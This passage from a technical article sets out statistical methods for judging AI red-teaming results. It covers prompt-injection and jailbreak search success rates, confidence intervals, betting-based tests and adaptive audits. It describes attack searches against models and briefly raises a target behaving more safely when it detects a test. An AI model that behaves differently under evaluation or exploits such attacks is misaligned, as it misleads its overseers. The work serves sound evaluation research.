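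Real runs of the same search can differ widely. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) adapted Go-Explore, a method that stores promising states and returns to them, to look for prompt injections against GPT-4o-mini. They ran two versions of the search with five random seeds each and counted the episodes that triggered a detector. The simpler version averaged 1.8 findings per run, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the more detailed version averaged 4.6, with a standard deviation of 6.0.

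One seed produced 16 of the detailed version's 23 findings. The other four averaged 1.75, about the same as the simpler version. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that results from a single seed are unreliable, but some of their other comparisons use only one. For example, they report that bonus rewards cut the detailed version's findings from 16 to 1 on the seed that had produced 16. The other seeds produced few findings even without the bonus, so much of that drop may be luck. They also estimate that 70 to 90 percent of findings were false positives, so the counts are a poor measure of real attacks.

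Differences between runs can also be no larger than chance would produce. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six combinations of model and scenario type three times each. The standard deviation of the success rate across runs averaged 7.1 percentage points and reached 11.5. The reported percentages are consistent with runs of only about six or ten tasks. With so few tasks, the success rate would often vary by 10 points or more between runs even if the tasks were independent trials with equal chances of success. These repeats therefore give no sign that the runs explored different attacks, though three runs could easily be too few to show it.

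### Goals, seeds and other clusters

Attempts on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. A test reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows this. Gray Swan trained an attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Fable 5.1 followed the injected instruction in 9.26 percent of attempts overall. The successful attempts came from 31 of the scenarios, and in each of the other nine, all 200 attempts failed.

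Treating the 8,000 attempts as independent gives a margin of 0.6 points around 9.26 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends adjusting for such clusters with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per goal and ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same goal. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9. The 8,000 attempts then provide about as much information as 383 independent ones, and the margin is 2.9 points.

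For the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, each scenario is one observation. The attacker broke 31 of the 40 scenarios, which gives a Wilson interval of 63 to 88 percent. This interval applies to similar scenarios only if the 40 are like a random sample of them. Even then, the attacker might do worse on new scenarios because it had trained on these 40.

A single goal can account for every success. In Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in 0.54 percent of 2,800 computer-use attempts, but all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was about 7.5 percent. The pooled interval, from 0.3 to 0.9 percent, describes neither that scenario nor the other 13. If scenarios are the unit, the attacker succeeded in 1 of 14, and the interval for the share of scenarios with a success is 1 to 31 percent.

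The two cards also show how much a frozen attacker's result can depend on the test. For Opus 5 with thinking enabled, the earlier card reports success in 0.56 percent of coding attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios. The later card reports 2.68 percent and 27 of 40. The attacker may have been stronger in the later test, but Anthropic had also changed the set-up so that some requests went to an older model. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference, unless results for whole scenarios vary widely between tests.

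Runs can form clusters too. If ten runs start from only two pools of prompts, five from each pool, the evaluator has closer to two observations than ten. In one test, Bhatt and colleagues combined three agents that all used the same random seed, and warn that such agents follow similar paths.

When every run attacks the same goals, averaging over runs doesn't remove the variation between goals. Suppose the true success rates of 40 goals have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If their average is used to estimate the success rate for a wider population of goals, its standard error is 30/√40 = 4.7 points, however many times the evaluator repeats the search. An interval built only from differences between runs applies only to the average over new runs on those 40 goals.

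### From one attempt to K attempts

If independent attempts on one goal each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The evaluator has to apply the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, to each goal separately and then average the results. Suppose each attempt succeeds 19 percent of the time on one goal and 1 percent on another. Over ten attempts, the chances of at least one success are 88 and 10 percent, which average 49 percent. Putting the average p of 10 percent into the formula gives 65 percent. When goals differ and each gets more than one attempt, using the average p always gives too high an answer, because more of the successes are repeats on goals where an attempt has already succeeded.

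The same error would be large in practice. On a Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card, single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on average. Applying the formula to that average would give a 38 percent chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0 percent.

Estimating p for each goal and then using the formula causes the opposite error. A goal with no successes in a small test gets an estimate of zero for every K, even if its true chance is small but positive. When K is no larger than the number of trials n, an unbiased estimator avoids this. If c of the n trials succeeded, it is

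1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K trials out of n. This is the share of all possible sets of K trials that contain a success. With 1 success in 10 trials and K = 5, it gives 50 percent, while the formula with p̂ = 0.1 gives 41 percent.

If K is larger than n, the evaluator has to extrapolate, and the answer depends on how many goals have very small chances of success. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this with data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of no success fell exponentially with K, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests fell much more slowly for most models, roughly like a power of K, because attacks kept failing on a few very resistant requests.

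*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses this pattern to make predictions. It fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the goals' success rates. If sₙ is the share of goals broken within n attempts, the predicted share for K attempts is

1 − (1 − sₙ)(n/K)^α,

where a small α means that many goals have success rates near zero. With 70 percent broken after 100 attempts and α = 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 85 percent. In tests with three attack methods, two targets and two judges, predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 trials per goal were off by 1.66 points on average. Using each goal's estimated p in the simple formula was off by 12.04 points.

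The method's interval comes from the uncertainty in α. If α has a standard error of 0.05, the interval in this example runs from 81 to 88 percent. This treats the 70 percent as exact, but with 159 goals sampled from a wider population, that figure alone would have a margin of error of about 7 points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also argues that success under repeated sampling doesn't follow a clean power law, so predictions far beyond the measured K are risky.

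### When no attempt succeeds

If n independent trials produce no failures, the exact 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. Zero failures in 520 trials give an upper bound of 0.57 percent, and zero in 2,100 give 0.14 percent. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would still pass 520 trials without a failure 95 percent of the time.

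The upper bound on a failure rate depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, each with ten attempts. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23 percent on the failure rate per attempt. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper bound of 2.3 percent on the share of similar scenarios that the same attacks would break within ten attempts.

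Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the last. Independent replication means starting again with a different operator or seed and no shared state. One clean campaign then gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the run-level rate, which is almost no information. Ten clean campaigns lower the bound to 26 percent, and it takes 29 to get below 10 percent. The clean verdicts within a campaign limit its path-average rate, but a weak search can have a low path average even against an unsafe model.

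Kaur therefore asks how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After n clean campaigns, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

If a search succeeds with probability q₁ = 0.9 on unsafe models and q₀ = 0.1 on safe ones, one clean campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If both rates are 0.9, the odds don't change. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, even five clean campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. A search can therefore provide evidence of safety only if it succeeds more often on unsafe models than on safe ones, which a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee.

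Suppose an unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 fixed prompts and a safe model fails half as often. Kaur calculates that matching the evidence from that one campaign would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. Fixed prompts give much stronger evidence when failures are more common. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, 520 prompts without a failure divide the odds that the model is unsafe by almost 14.

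Kaur's campaign rates are illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate q₁, the evaluator has to run the same search against a positive control, a model known to have the failure. The browser test had a similar check. Its attacks succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against the older Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the clean result for Opus 5 wasn't due to attacks that never work. But an attacker who adapted to the new safeguards might do better.

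A small control experiment also leaves q₁ uncertain. If the search succeeds in 9 of 10 runs against the unsafe model, the Wilson interval for q₁ runs from 0.60 to 0.98. If q₁ is 0.60 and q₀ is still 0.1, one clean campaign would divide the odds that the target is unsafe by only 2.25. The rate q₀ may be even harder to estimate, because the evaluator needs a model already known to be acceptably safe. And if the target behaves more safely when it detects a test but the control model doesn't, the control experiment will make the search look more informative than it is.

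## Which intervals stay valid however the prompts are chosen?

Fresh trials and repeated runs need attempts beyond the search, but an evaluator can also compute a valid interval for the path-average rate from the search's own verdicts, whatever rule picks the prompts. This works even for token and mutation searches, which may have no limiting rate. The evaluator has to fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them, including those whose prompts the search later discards.

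### An interval for the path average

After n attempts, the observed rate p̂ differs from the path-average rate by the average of the martingale differences Dₜ:

p̂ − p_path = (1/n) Σₜ (Yₜ − pₜ) = (1/n) Σₜ Dₜ.

The expected value of this error is zero whatever the search does, but an interval also requires a limit on how far the sum of the Dₜ can stray. Given the history, Dₜ is either 1 − pₜ or −pₜ, and these two values are always exactly 1 apart. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that a variable with mean zero and a range of length 1 satisfies, for any number λ,

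E[ exp(λDₜ) | Hₜ₋₁ ] ≤ exp(λ²/8).

The right-hand side doesn't contain pₜ, so it is the same whichever prompt the search picks. Applying the inequality to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start gives

E[ exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) ] ≤ exp(nλ²/8).

A variable that is never negative exceeds c times its expected value with probability at most 1/c. The probability that p̂ is too high by ε or more is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to an estimate that is too low. Setting 2 exp(−2nε²) to 0.05 gives the Hoeffding-Azuma interval:

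p̂ ± √( ln(40) / (2n) ).

*PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) gives a more general form of the underlying inequality, in which the length of the range can differ between steps.

At n = 1,000 the half-width is 4.3 percentage points, whatever the observed rate. The Wald interval has a half-width of 2.8 points at an observed rate of 30 percent, and matching that would take about 2.3 times as many attempts. The wider interval has at least 95 percent coverage at every sample size, without any assumption about convergence, stability or the number of peaks.

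The proof also works if the history includes the prompt that the search is about to send. The same interval then covers the average of f(x) over the prompts actually sent.

### Why the binomial variance is usually too large here

For the path average, the relevant variance is the average of pₜ(1 − pₜ). The binomial formula uses p̄(1 − p̄) instead, where p̄ is the path average. The difference between them is

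p̄(1 − p̄) − (1/n) Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ) = (1/n) Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)².

The right-hand side is the spread of the failure probabilities along the path. That spread is part of what the path average describes, so it doesn't make p̂ a worse estimate of that average. In the run that made 8 attempts with style B and 12 with style C, p̄ is 0.40 and the binomial variance is 0.24, but the average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) is 0.18. The ordinary interval is therefore about 15 percent wider than necessary. If the target always gives the same response to the same prompt, every f(x) is 0 or 1, and the observed rate exactly equals the average over the prompts sent.

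So an interval that is far too narrow for the average over new runs can be slightly too wide for the path average of the run it came from. The ordinary interval still has no guaranteed coverage for the path average, because it assumes a normal distribution, and chance results early in a search can determine how much its later verdicts vary. It is a reasonable approximation in a long run whose mix of prompts stabilizes. The Hoeffding-Azuma interval is safer when the evaluator can't check whether the mix has stabilized.

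### A lower bound on the worst-case rate

Since no pₜ can exceed the worst-case rate, a valid lower bound on the path average is also a valid lower bound on the worst-case rate. For a one-sided 95 percent bound, ln(20) replaces ln(40) in the formula. With 300 failures in 1,000 attempts, the lower bound is 0.300 − 0.039 = 0.261, so the worst-case rate is at least 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

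For the worst-case rate alone, the exact binomial method gives a slightly tighter lower bound. We can model each attempt as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and failing if the number is below pₜ. If no allowed prompt fails more often than q, raising every pₜ to q can only add failures, so the failure count is no more likely to reach any given number than a binomial count with rate q. The exact binomial bound therefore holds for any search with a fixed number of attempts. For 300 failures in 1,000 attempts, it is 27.6 percent. For 10 failures in 1,000, it is 0.54 percent, while the Hoeffding-Azuma bound is below zero and gives no information.

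Applying these bounds only to the best prompt's record would reintroduce selection bias. The bounds also apply to the rate of recorded failures, so a search that finds responses the judge wrongly marks as failures can inflate them. They will often be lower than a bound from fresh trials of the strongest prompt, since the count includes every weak attempt, but they require no extra trials.

### Why there is no matching upper bound

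If a search is very unlikely to try some prompt, a method with 95 percent coverage must almost always give an upper bound of 100 percent on the worst-case rate, which is useless. Suppose two targets behave identically except on one prompt, where the second always fails, and the search has less than one chance in a thousand of trying that prompt. The second target's worst-case rate is 100 percent, so the method must give it an upper bound of 100 percent in at least 95 percent of runs. But the two targets produce the same data in over 99.9 percent of runs, so the method must also give the first target a bound of 100 percent in at least 94.9 percent of runs.

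An evaluator can avoid this only by assuming something about the untried prompts, testing every prompt on a short list, or ignoring failures that are rare in a fixed distribution of inputs. Guigues took the first approach and assumed a dome-shaped failure curve. The third ignores very rare failures even if they are severe enough to matter. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe model fails on fewer than about 1.4 prompts in 100,000 and a safe one fails half as often, even 100,000 random prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. For Kaur, the most important open question about this result is how adaptive search would change it for rare harms.

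### Betting against a hypothesis

The intervals described so far require the number of attempts to be fixed in advance, but most searches have no natural endpoint, and evaluators watch the results as they come in. Tests based on betting allow evaluators to stop at any time.

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that no attempt has more than a 10 percent chance of failure. If the gambler suspects a rate of 30 percent, each failure multiplies the money by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. This is a likelihood-ratio test, because each factor is the probability of the verdict under the suspected rate divided by its probability under the hypothesis. If the chance of failure is exactly 10 percent, the expected factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.70/0.90) = 1. If the chance is lower, the gambler loses money on average. Both results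 hold however the search picks the next prompt.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | pass | failure | pass | pass | failure | pass | failure | pass | failure |
| Money | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 4.23 | 3.29 | 9.88 | 7.68 | 23.05 |

The money passes 20 at the ninth attempt, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis at the 5 percent level. This follows from Ville's inequality, which states that if the hypothesis is true, the money ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the expected money at the end is at most 1, because no bet was favorable. The chance of reaching 20 therefore can't be above 5 percent, since the expected money would then be above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

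A process like this, whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true, is called an e-process. Allowing the evaluator to stop at any time makes the test weaker. If the evaluator had fixed nine attempts in advance, four or more failures would have a probability of only 0.8 percent at a true rate of 10 percent, whereas the betting test only just rejects that rate at the 5 percent level.

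Rejecting the hypothesis shows that some attempt had more than a 10 percent chance of failure, so the worst-case rate is above 10 percent. The path average may still be lower. If the failure probability alternates between 18 and 0 percent, the path average is 9 percent, but a gambler who bets only on the 18 percent steps will eventually win enough to reject the hypothesis. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) makes the same distinction between a hypothesis about every step and one about the average, and points out that rejecting the claim that one forecaster is better at every step is often unsurprising.

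### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses betting to find how many false records a claim can withstand. Khosravi and Huo studied public leaderboards, where people can rig the votes that rank AI models. In replays of 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, a few hundred rigged votes made standard confidence intervals certify false rankings. Their method certified that the rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes.

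Their calculation for altered votes also works for a judge that wrongly records failures. In the betting example, recording a pass as a failure changes its factor from 0.78 to 3, so the gambler ends with 3.86 times as much money. The run with 8 hits in 20 attempts would leave the gambler with about 321 units. Dividing by 3.86 twice leaves 21.6, which is still above 20, but a third division leaves 5.6. The evaluator could therefore report that the worst-case rate of true failures is above 10 percent unless the judge wrongly recorded more than two failures. This holds even if the judge's mistakes affected the search, and it requires no estimate of the judge's error rate.

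### Intervals that an evaluator can watch

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every attempt, and with 95 percent probability all of the intervals contain their estimands. The estimand can change between attempts, as the path average does. To build a confidence sequence, the evaluator bets against every candidate value at once and keeps each value for which the money from its bets has not reached a set threshold.

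For the path average, the quantity in the Hoeffding-Azuma proof already behaves like the gambler's money. For a fixed λ, the process

exp( λ(D₁ + … + Dₜ) − λ²t/8 )

starts at 1 and never increases on average. Applying Ville's inequality in both directions gives the margin

ln(40)/(λt) + λ/8

at every t simultaneously. With λ = 0.172, the margin at 1,000 attempts is 4.3 points, the same as for the interval with a fixed sample size. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) proves the general version of this result, that the limit for n attempts also holds at all later sample sizes. An evaluator who plans 1,000 attempts can therefore look after every one without widening the interval at the end. The cost comes at other sample sizes, because the margin never falls below 2.1 points.

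Herbert Robbins avoided this in 1970 by spreading the starting money over many values of λ in a bell curve. If the curve is tuned for 1,000 attempts, the margin is

(1/t) √( (t/4 + r) × ln( (t/4 + r) / (0.0025 r) ) ), with r = 31.5.

A simpler method divides the 5 percent error allowance among the attempts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives attempt n a fraction 6/(π²n²) of the allowance, and these fractions add up to 1. The margin at attempt n is the ordinary Hoeffding margin for that smaller allowance.

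| Margin in percentage points | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample size | 13.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| One λ, tuned for 1,000 | 23.6 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Many λ, tuned for 1,000 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Gradual spending | 25.9 | 9.5 | 3.4 |

Mixing many values of λ widens the margin by only half a percentage point at the planned length, and it gives much narrower margins than gradual spending at all three lengths. None of these margins depends on the observed rate, so they are too wide when failures are rare. Choe and Ramdas give a version that adapts to the variance of the data.

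They developed it to compare forecasters. Its estimand is the mean, over the rounds so far, of the expected difference in score given the past, which is the same kind of quantity as the path average. They make no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so the outcomes may even depend on the forecasts. In data from 25,165 baseball games, their confidence sequence showed from about game 10,000 onwards that betting odds had predicted better on average than the website FiveThirtyEight.

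### An audit with two opposed hypotheses

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what an evaluator can conclude from a small number of test cases, often 10 to 50, when earlier results determine both the next case and when to stop. Their tests can end in either a finding of failure or a pass.

A failure mode here is a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold q. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that the search strategy will reach a failure mode within m cases and that every group it picks from then on will also be one. The audit finds a failure if it rejects the model's hypothesis, and the system passes if the audit rejects the auditor's. Since the two hypotheses can't both be true, each test can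 use the full 5 percent error allowance.

The test of the model's hypothesis is a likelihood-ratio bet like the one above. At every step, the auditor picks a group and draws a random case from it. If q is 0.85 and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 0.60, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 2.67 and a right one by 0.71. If the group's true accuracy is 0.60, the money typically reaches 20 after about 16 cases. If the true accuracy is 0.80, the group is still a failure mode, but the money tends to shrink because 0.60 is too far below the true accuracy. Betting on 0.80 would make the money grow, but it would take about 330 cases to reach 20.

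Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the auditor use earlier cases to estimate which accuracy to bet on. Another variant splits the starting money among gamblers who start betting at different steps, so that the auditor doesn't lose most of it while still learning where to look.

The auditor's hypothesis is harder to test because it includes a prediction. Before case m, the results can't rule out that the auditor will still find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject the auditor's hypothesis before case m more often than the test's error rate allows. From case m onwards, the auditor can bet that the chosen groups have an accuracy above q.

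Passing the audit shows only that at least one group chosen from case m onwards met the threshold, which could happen because the auditor was searching in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing certifies the absence of failure modes if the auditor's strategy is consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the accuracy of the groups it picks converges to a value below q. Random sampling combined with a suitable model of where errors occur can be consistent, as can some bandit algorithms, but a mutation search that gets stuck is not. The result holds only as m grows without limit, so it gives no bound on the chance that a consistent auditor has missed something after 40 cases. Like every guarantee from these betting and martingale methods, it applies only to the system as it was during the test.

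### How the audits performed

Zhou and colleagues tested their methods on 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. They set q at 0.85, ε at 5 percent and m at 40, allowed at most 250 cases per audit, and ran 100 audits per setting. In some settings the simulated model was weak at chemistry, with an accuracy of 0.25 to 0.40 in the worst of these and 0.60 to 0.77 in the mildest.

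When the model had no failure mode, no method falsely reported one. This is consistent with the 5 percent guarantee but tests it only weakly, because chemistry accuracy was 0.92 to 0.96, well above the threshold. When there was a failure mode, an auditor who knew its location could prove it in 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to learn the location needed more, and the most successful of them used both estimated bets and gamblers starting at different steps.

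Audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance found fewer failures, and flawed models often passed them. These passes were statistically valid for those audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of safety.

A second experiment used real errors by a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of 2,268 items overall, but on only 58 percent in the worst of 28 categories. With the threshold q set at 0.83, 11 categories fell below it. The adaptive auditor learned to sample mainly from the weak categories without any prior information about which ones were weak.

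Two features limit what this framework can establish in red-teaming. A prompt that always breaks the model does not count as a failure mode if it belongs to no weak group that is large enough. Attackers also usually write their own prompts instead of drawing them from a known distribution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a failure found this way may affect a smaller share of inputs than ε, and that a result of no failures applies only to the kind of prompts the generator produces.

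### The cost in wider benchmark intervals

Other work from 2026 applies confidence sequences to a fixed list of test questions. The estimand is the average over the whole list, which does not depend on which questions the evaluator picks first.

*CELEUS* (2026) simulates an evaluator who stops as soon as the interval is 5 percentage points wide. Intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1 percent of the time, although the intended limit was 5 percent. Cer-Eval had used the same data to group the questions and to compute the interval. Intervals from methods based on e-processes missed 2.1 to 3.0 percent of the time.

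On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, a standard betting method with random sampling needed a median of 8,144 questions to reach that width. A Wald interval with a sample size fixed in advance would need at most about 1,540, partly because the betting intervals also cover accuracy on similar questions beyond the list. The method in *CELEUS* reduced the betting method's number to 3,242 by using a smaller model's predictions for the unanswered questions and picking the questions where those predictions seemed least reliable.

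*Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies the software that runs AI agents, gives another example of how much looser a bound can be when it must stay valid as the sample grows. An upper bound on one of its error rates was 19.2 percent under that requirement, compared with 6.6 percent for a fixed sample. Both bounds adapt to the variance, unlike those in the table of margins.

Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always reduce the number needed. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that a question with a very small chance of selection forces the gambler to bet cautiously. If that question comes up, its result needs a large weight, and a large bet could then lose more money than the gambler has. If one question is a tenth as likely to come up as under uniform sampling, the largest safe bet against a candidate accuracy of 50 percent falls by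 a factor of seven. In their experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes reached the target interval width sooner than more elaborate rules.

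## Can search results be turned into a failure rate for ordinary use?

The intervals so far describe the prompts that a search sends. A developer usually also wants the ordinary-use rate, p_use, which is the failure rate on normal users' prompts. An evaluator can estimate p_use from the search's verdicts by giving less weight to failures on prompts that the search sends more often than users do, and more weight to failures on prompts that it sends less often.

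### Reweighting the verdicts

Let qₜ(x) be the probability, given the history Hₜ₋₁, that the search sends prompt x at step t. As before, Q(x) is the prompt's share of ordinary use and f(x) is its failure probability. The importance weight of the prompt sent at step t is

wₜ = Q(Xₜ) / qₜ(Xₜ),

and the estimate of the ordinary-use rate is the average of wₜYₜ over the n attempts. Given the history, the expected value of one term is

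E[wₜYₜ | Hₜ₋₁] = Σₓ qₜ(x) × (Q(x)/qₜ(x)) × f(x) = Σₓ Q(x) f(x) = p_use.

The sampling probability qₜ cancels in the expected value of wₜYₜ, so the search may change its sampling rule after every verdict. Each wₜYₜ − p_use is a martingale difference, meaning that its expected value is zero given the earlier results, so the estimate is unbiased if the evaluator fixes n in advance. Dividing by n also avoids the bias in a bandit's recorded failure rates.

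The evaluator has to know both Q(x) and qₜ(x) for every prompt sent. The search must also have some chance of sending every user prompt that can cause a failure. If half of the failures in ordinary use come from prompts the search can never send, the estimate settles at half the true rate.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an adaptive search that meets both conditions. It looks for inputs that make a small language model produce a particular next token. After each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to find which input tokens promote that output, and raises their probability in the next batch. It draws each token independently with known probabilities, so the probability of a whole input is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Every token that was possible at the start stays possible. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming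 method can become an importance-sampling method if someone can compute the ratios.

Nobody can turn the results of most prompt optimisers into a failure rate for ordinary use. A gradient-guided token search only tries strings that differ slightly from its current one, so almost every ordinary prompt has zero probability of being tried at any given step. A bandit that always picks the style with the highest upper confidence bound gives the other styles no chance at that step. Red-Bandit offers this rule and another that picks a random style 10 percent of the time, which gives each of its ten styles at least a 1 percent chance.

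An attacking language model can in principle write almost any text, and an evaluator with access to its token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a prompt. But if the model reasons before it writes, that probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to the prompt. Discarding near-duplicates also changes the probabilities. Even when the evaluator can compute each prompt's weight (its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability under the attacker), the weights may be too uneven to use. If each of a prompt's 50 tokens is half as likely under the attacker as in ordinary use, the prompt's weight is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

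Q(x) is also a problem, because developers have logs of users' prompts but no formula for their probabilities. They can instead sort the logged prompts into families. The search picks a family with a known probability, then draws a logged prompt from it at random. The prompt's weight is the family's share of ordinary use divided by the probability of picking that family, so developers don't need the probability of an individual prompt. This method prevents the search from inventing prompts, but an invented prompt that no user would send would have a weight of zero anyway.

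### A precise estimate with a loose upper bound

Suppose one family of prompts makes up 0.1 percent of ordinary use and causes failures 30 percent of the time. A search draws each prompt from this family with probability 0.5 and otherwise from the rest of ordinary use. In 1,000 attempts, it sends 500 prompts from the family, of which 150 cause failures, and 500 other prompts, of which none do.

The raw failure rate is 150/1,000, or 15 percent. A prompt from the family has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other prompt has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weighted estimate is therefore 150 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. The usual normal interval, computed from the spread of the weighted verdicts, runs from 0.026 to 0.034 percent.

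That interval is far too narrow because it is calculated as if the rest of ordinary use never failed. A single failure among the other 500 prompts would have raised the estimate from 0.03 to 0.23 percent. If prompts like those fail 0.1 percent of the time, the true ordinary-use rate is 0.13 percent. But 61 percent of studies would find no failures among the 500, and in each of those studies the interval would miss the true rate.

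Bounding the two parts separately gives a more accurate picture.

| Part of ordinary use | Share | Failures | Contribution to the rate | Upper bound on the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family | 0.1% | 150 of 500 | 0.03% | 0.034% |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 0 of 500 | 0% | 0.60% |

The upper bounds add up to about 0.63 percent, 21 times the estimate. Nearly all of that total comes from the part where the search found nothing, through the usual bound for zero failures, so testing the family further would hardly change it. For a strict 95 percent guarantee, the evaluator has to divide the error allowance between the two parts. Giving nine tenths of it to the second part makes the total about 0.65 percent.

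If the evaluator had drawn all 1,000 prompts from ordinary use, there would have been a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures, which would have given an upper bound of 0.30 percent. The search was therefore worse for getting an upper bound. But it showed that the rate is at least about 0.026 percent, and measuring the family's contribution as precisely would take about 700,000 ordinary prompts.

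An adaptive search tends to make this imbalance worse. If early failures lead it to pick the family 90 percent of the time, the weight of every other prompt rises to 9.99, and one failure on such a prompt would add a percentage point to the estimate. The Hoeffding-Azuma interval remains valid, but its margin, which is 8.6 percentage points with the original 50-50 split, grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. An evaluator can limit the weights by drawing a fixed share ε of prompts from ordinary use, since no weight can then exceed 1/ε.

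### Weights that steady the variance

A normal-approximation interval for the weighted estimate can fail even when every part of ordinary use gets many attempts, because chance results early in the search affect later sampling. The same can happen with tied bandit arms. In *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) give the example of a search that tests two equally good options equally often for a while, then mostly uses the one that looks better.

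Suppose both options are attack styles, each with a 30 percent failure rate, and we want to estimate the rate for the first. If the search picks the first style with probability gₜ at step t, the weighted verdict Γₜ is Yₜ/gₜ when the search uses that style and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.3/gₜ − 0.09, which is 0.24 if the style does better in the early comparison and gets 90 percent of later attempts, but 2.91 if it does worse and gets 10 percent.

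The remedy is a second weight hₜ, which the evaluator sets before seeing what happens at step t:

θ̂ = Σₜ hₜΓₜ / Σₜ hₜ.

Because hₜ depends only on the history, each hₜ(Γₜ − θ) is still a martingale difference, where θ is the style's true rate. If hₜ is one divided by the standard deviation σₜ of Γₜ given the history, every term has a variance of 1 and the total is exactly n. A central limit theorem for martingale differences then applies, and the standard error of θ̂ is

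√n / Σₜ (1/σₜ).

For example, suppose the search picks the style 50 percent of the time for 500 steps and 10 percent of the time for the next 500. The standard deviation σₜ rises from 0.71 to 1.71, so the later terms get less than half the weight of the earlier ones. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.1 with equal weights. The estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, because Σ hₜ is random, but the interval has the right coverage when the search run is long.

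The evaluator doesn't know σₜ, but for a single style hₜ = √gₜ is enough, as Bibaut and Kallus report from earlier work by Hadad and colleagues. For a mixture such as ordinary use, the evaluator has to estimate σₜ with only one observation per step. Bibaut and Kallus describe a method that reuses all earlier verdicts, reweighted to match the current sampling rule. It requires a number of attempts fixed in advance and sampling probabilities that shrink no faster than 1/√t. Another method avoids modelling the outcomes but requires the search to behave similarly from run to run, and it often doesn't when two styles tie.

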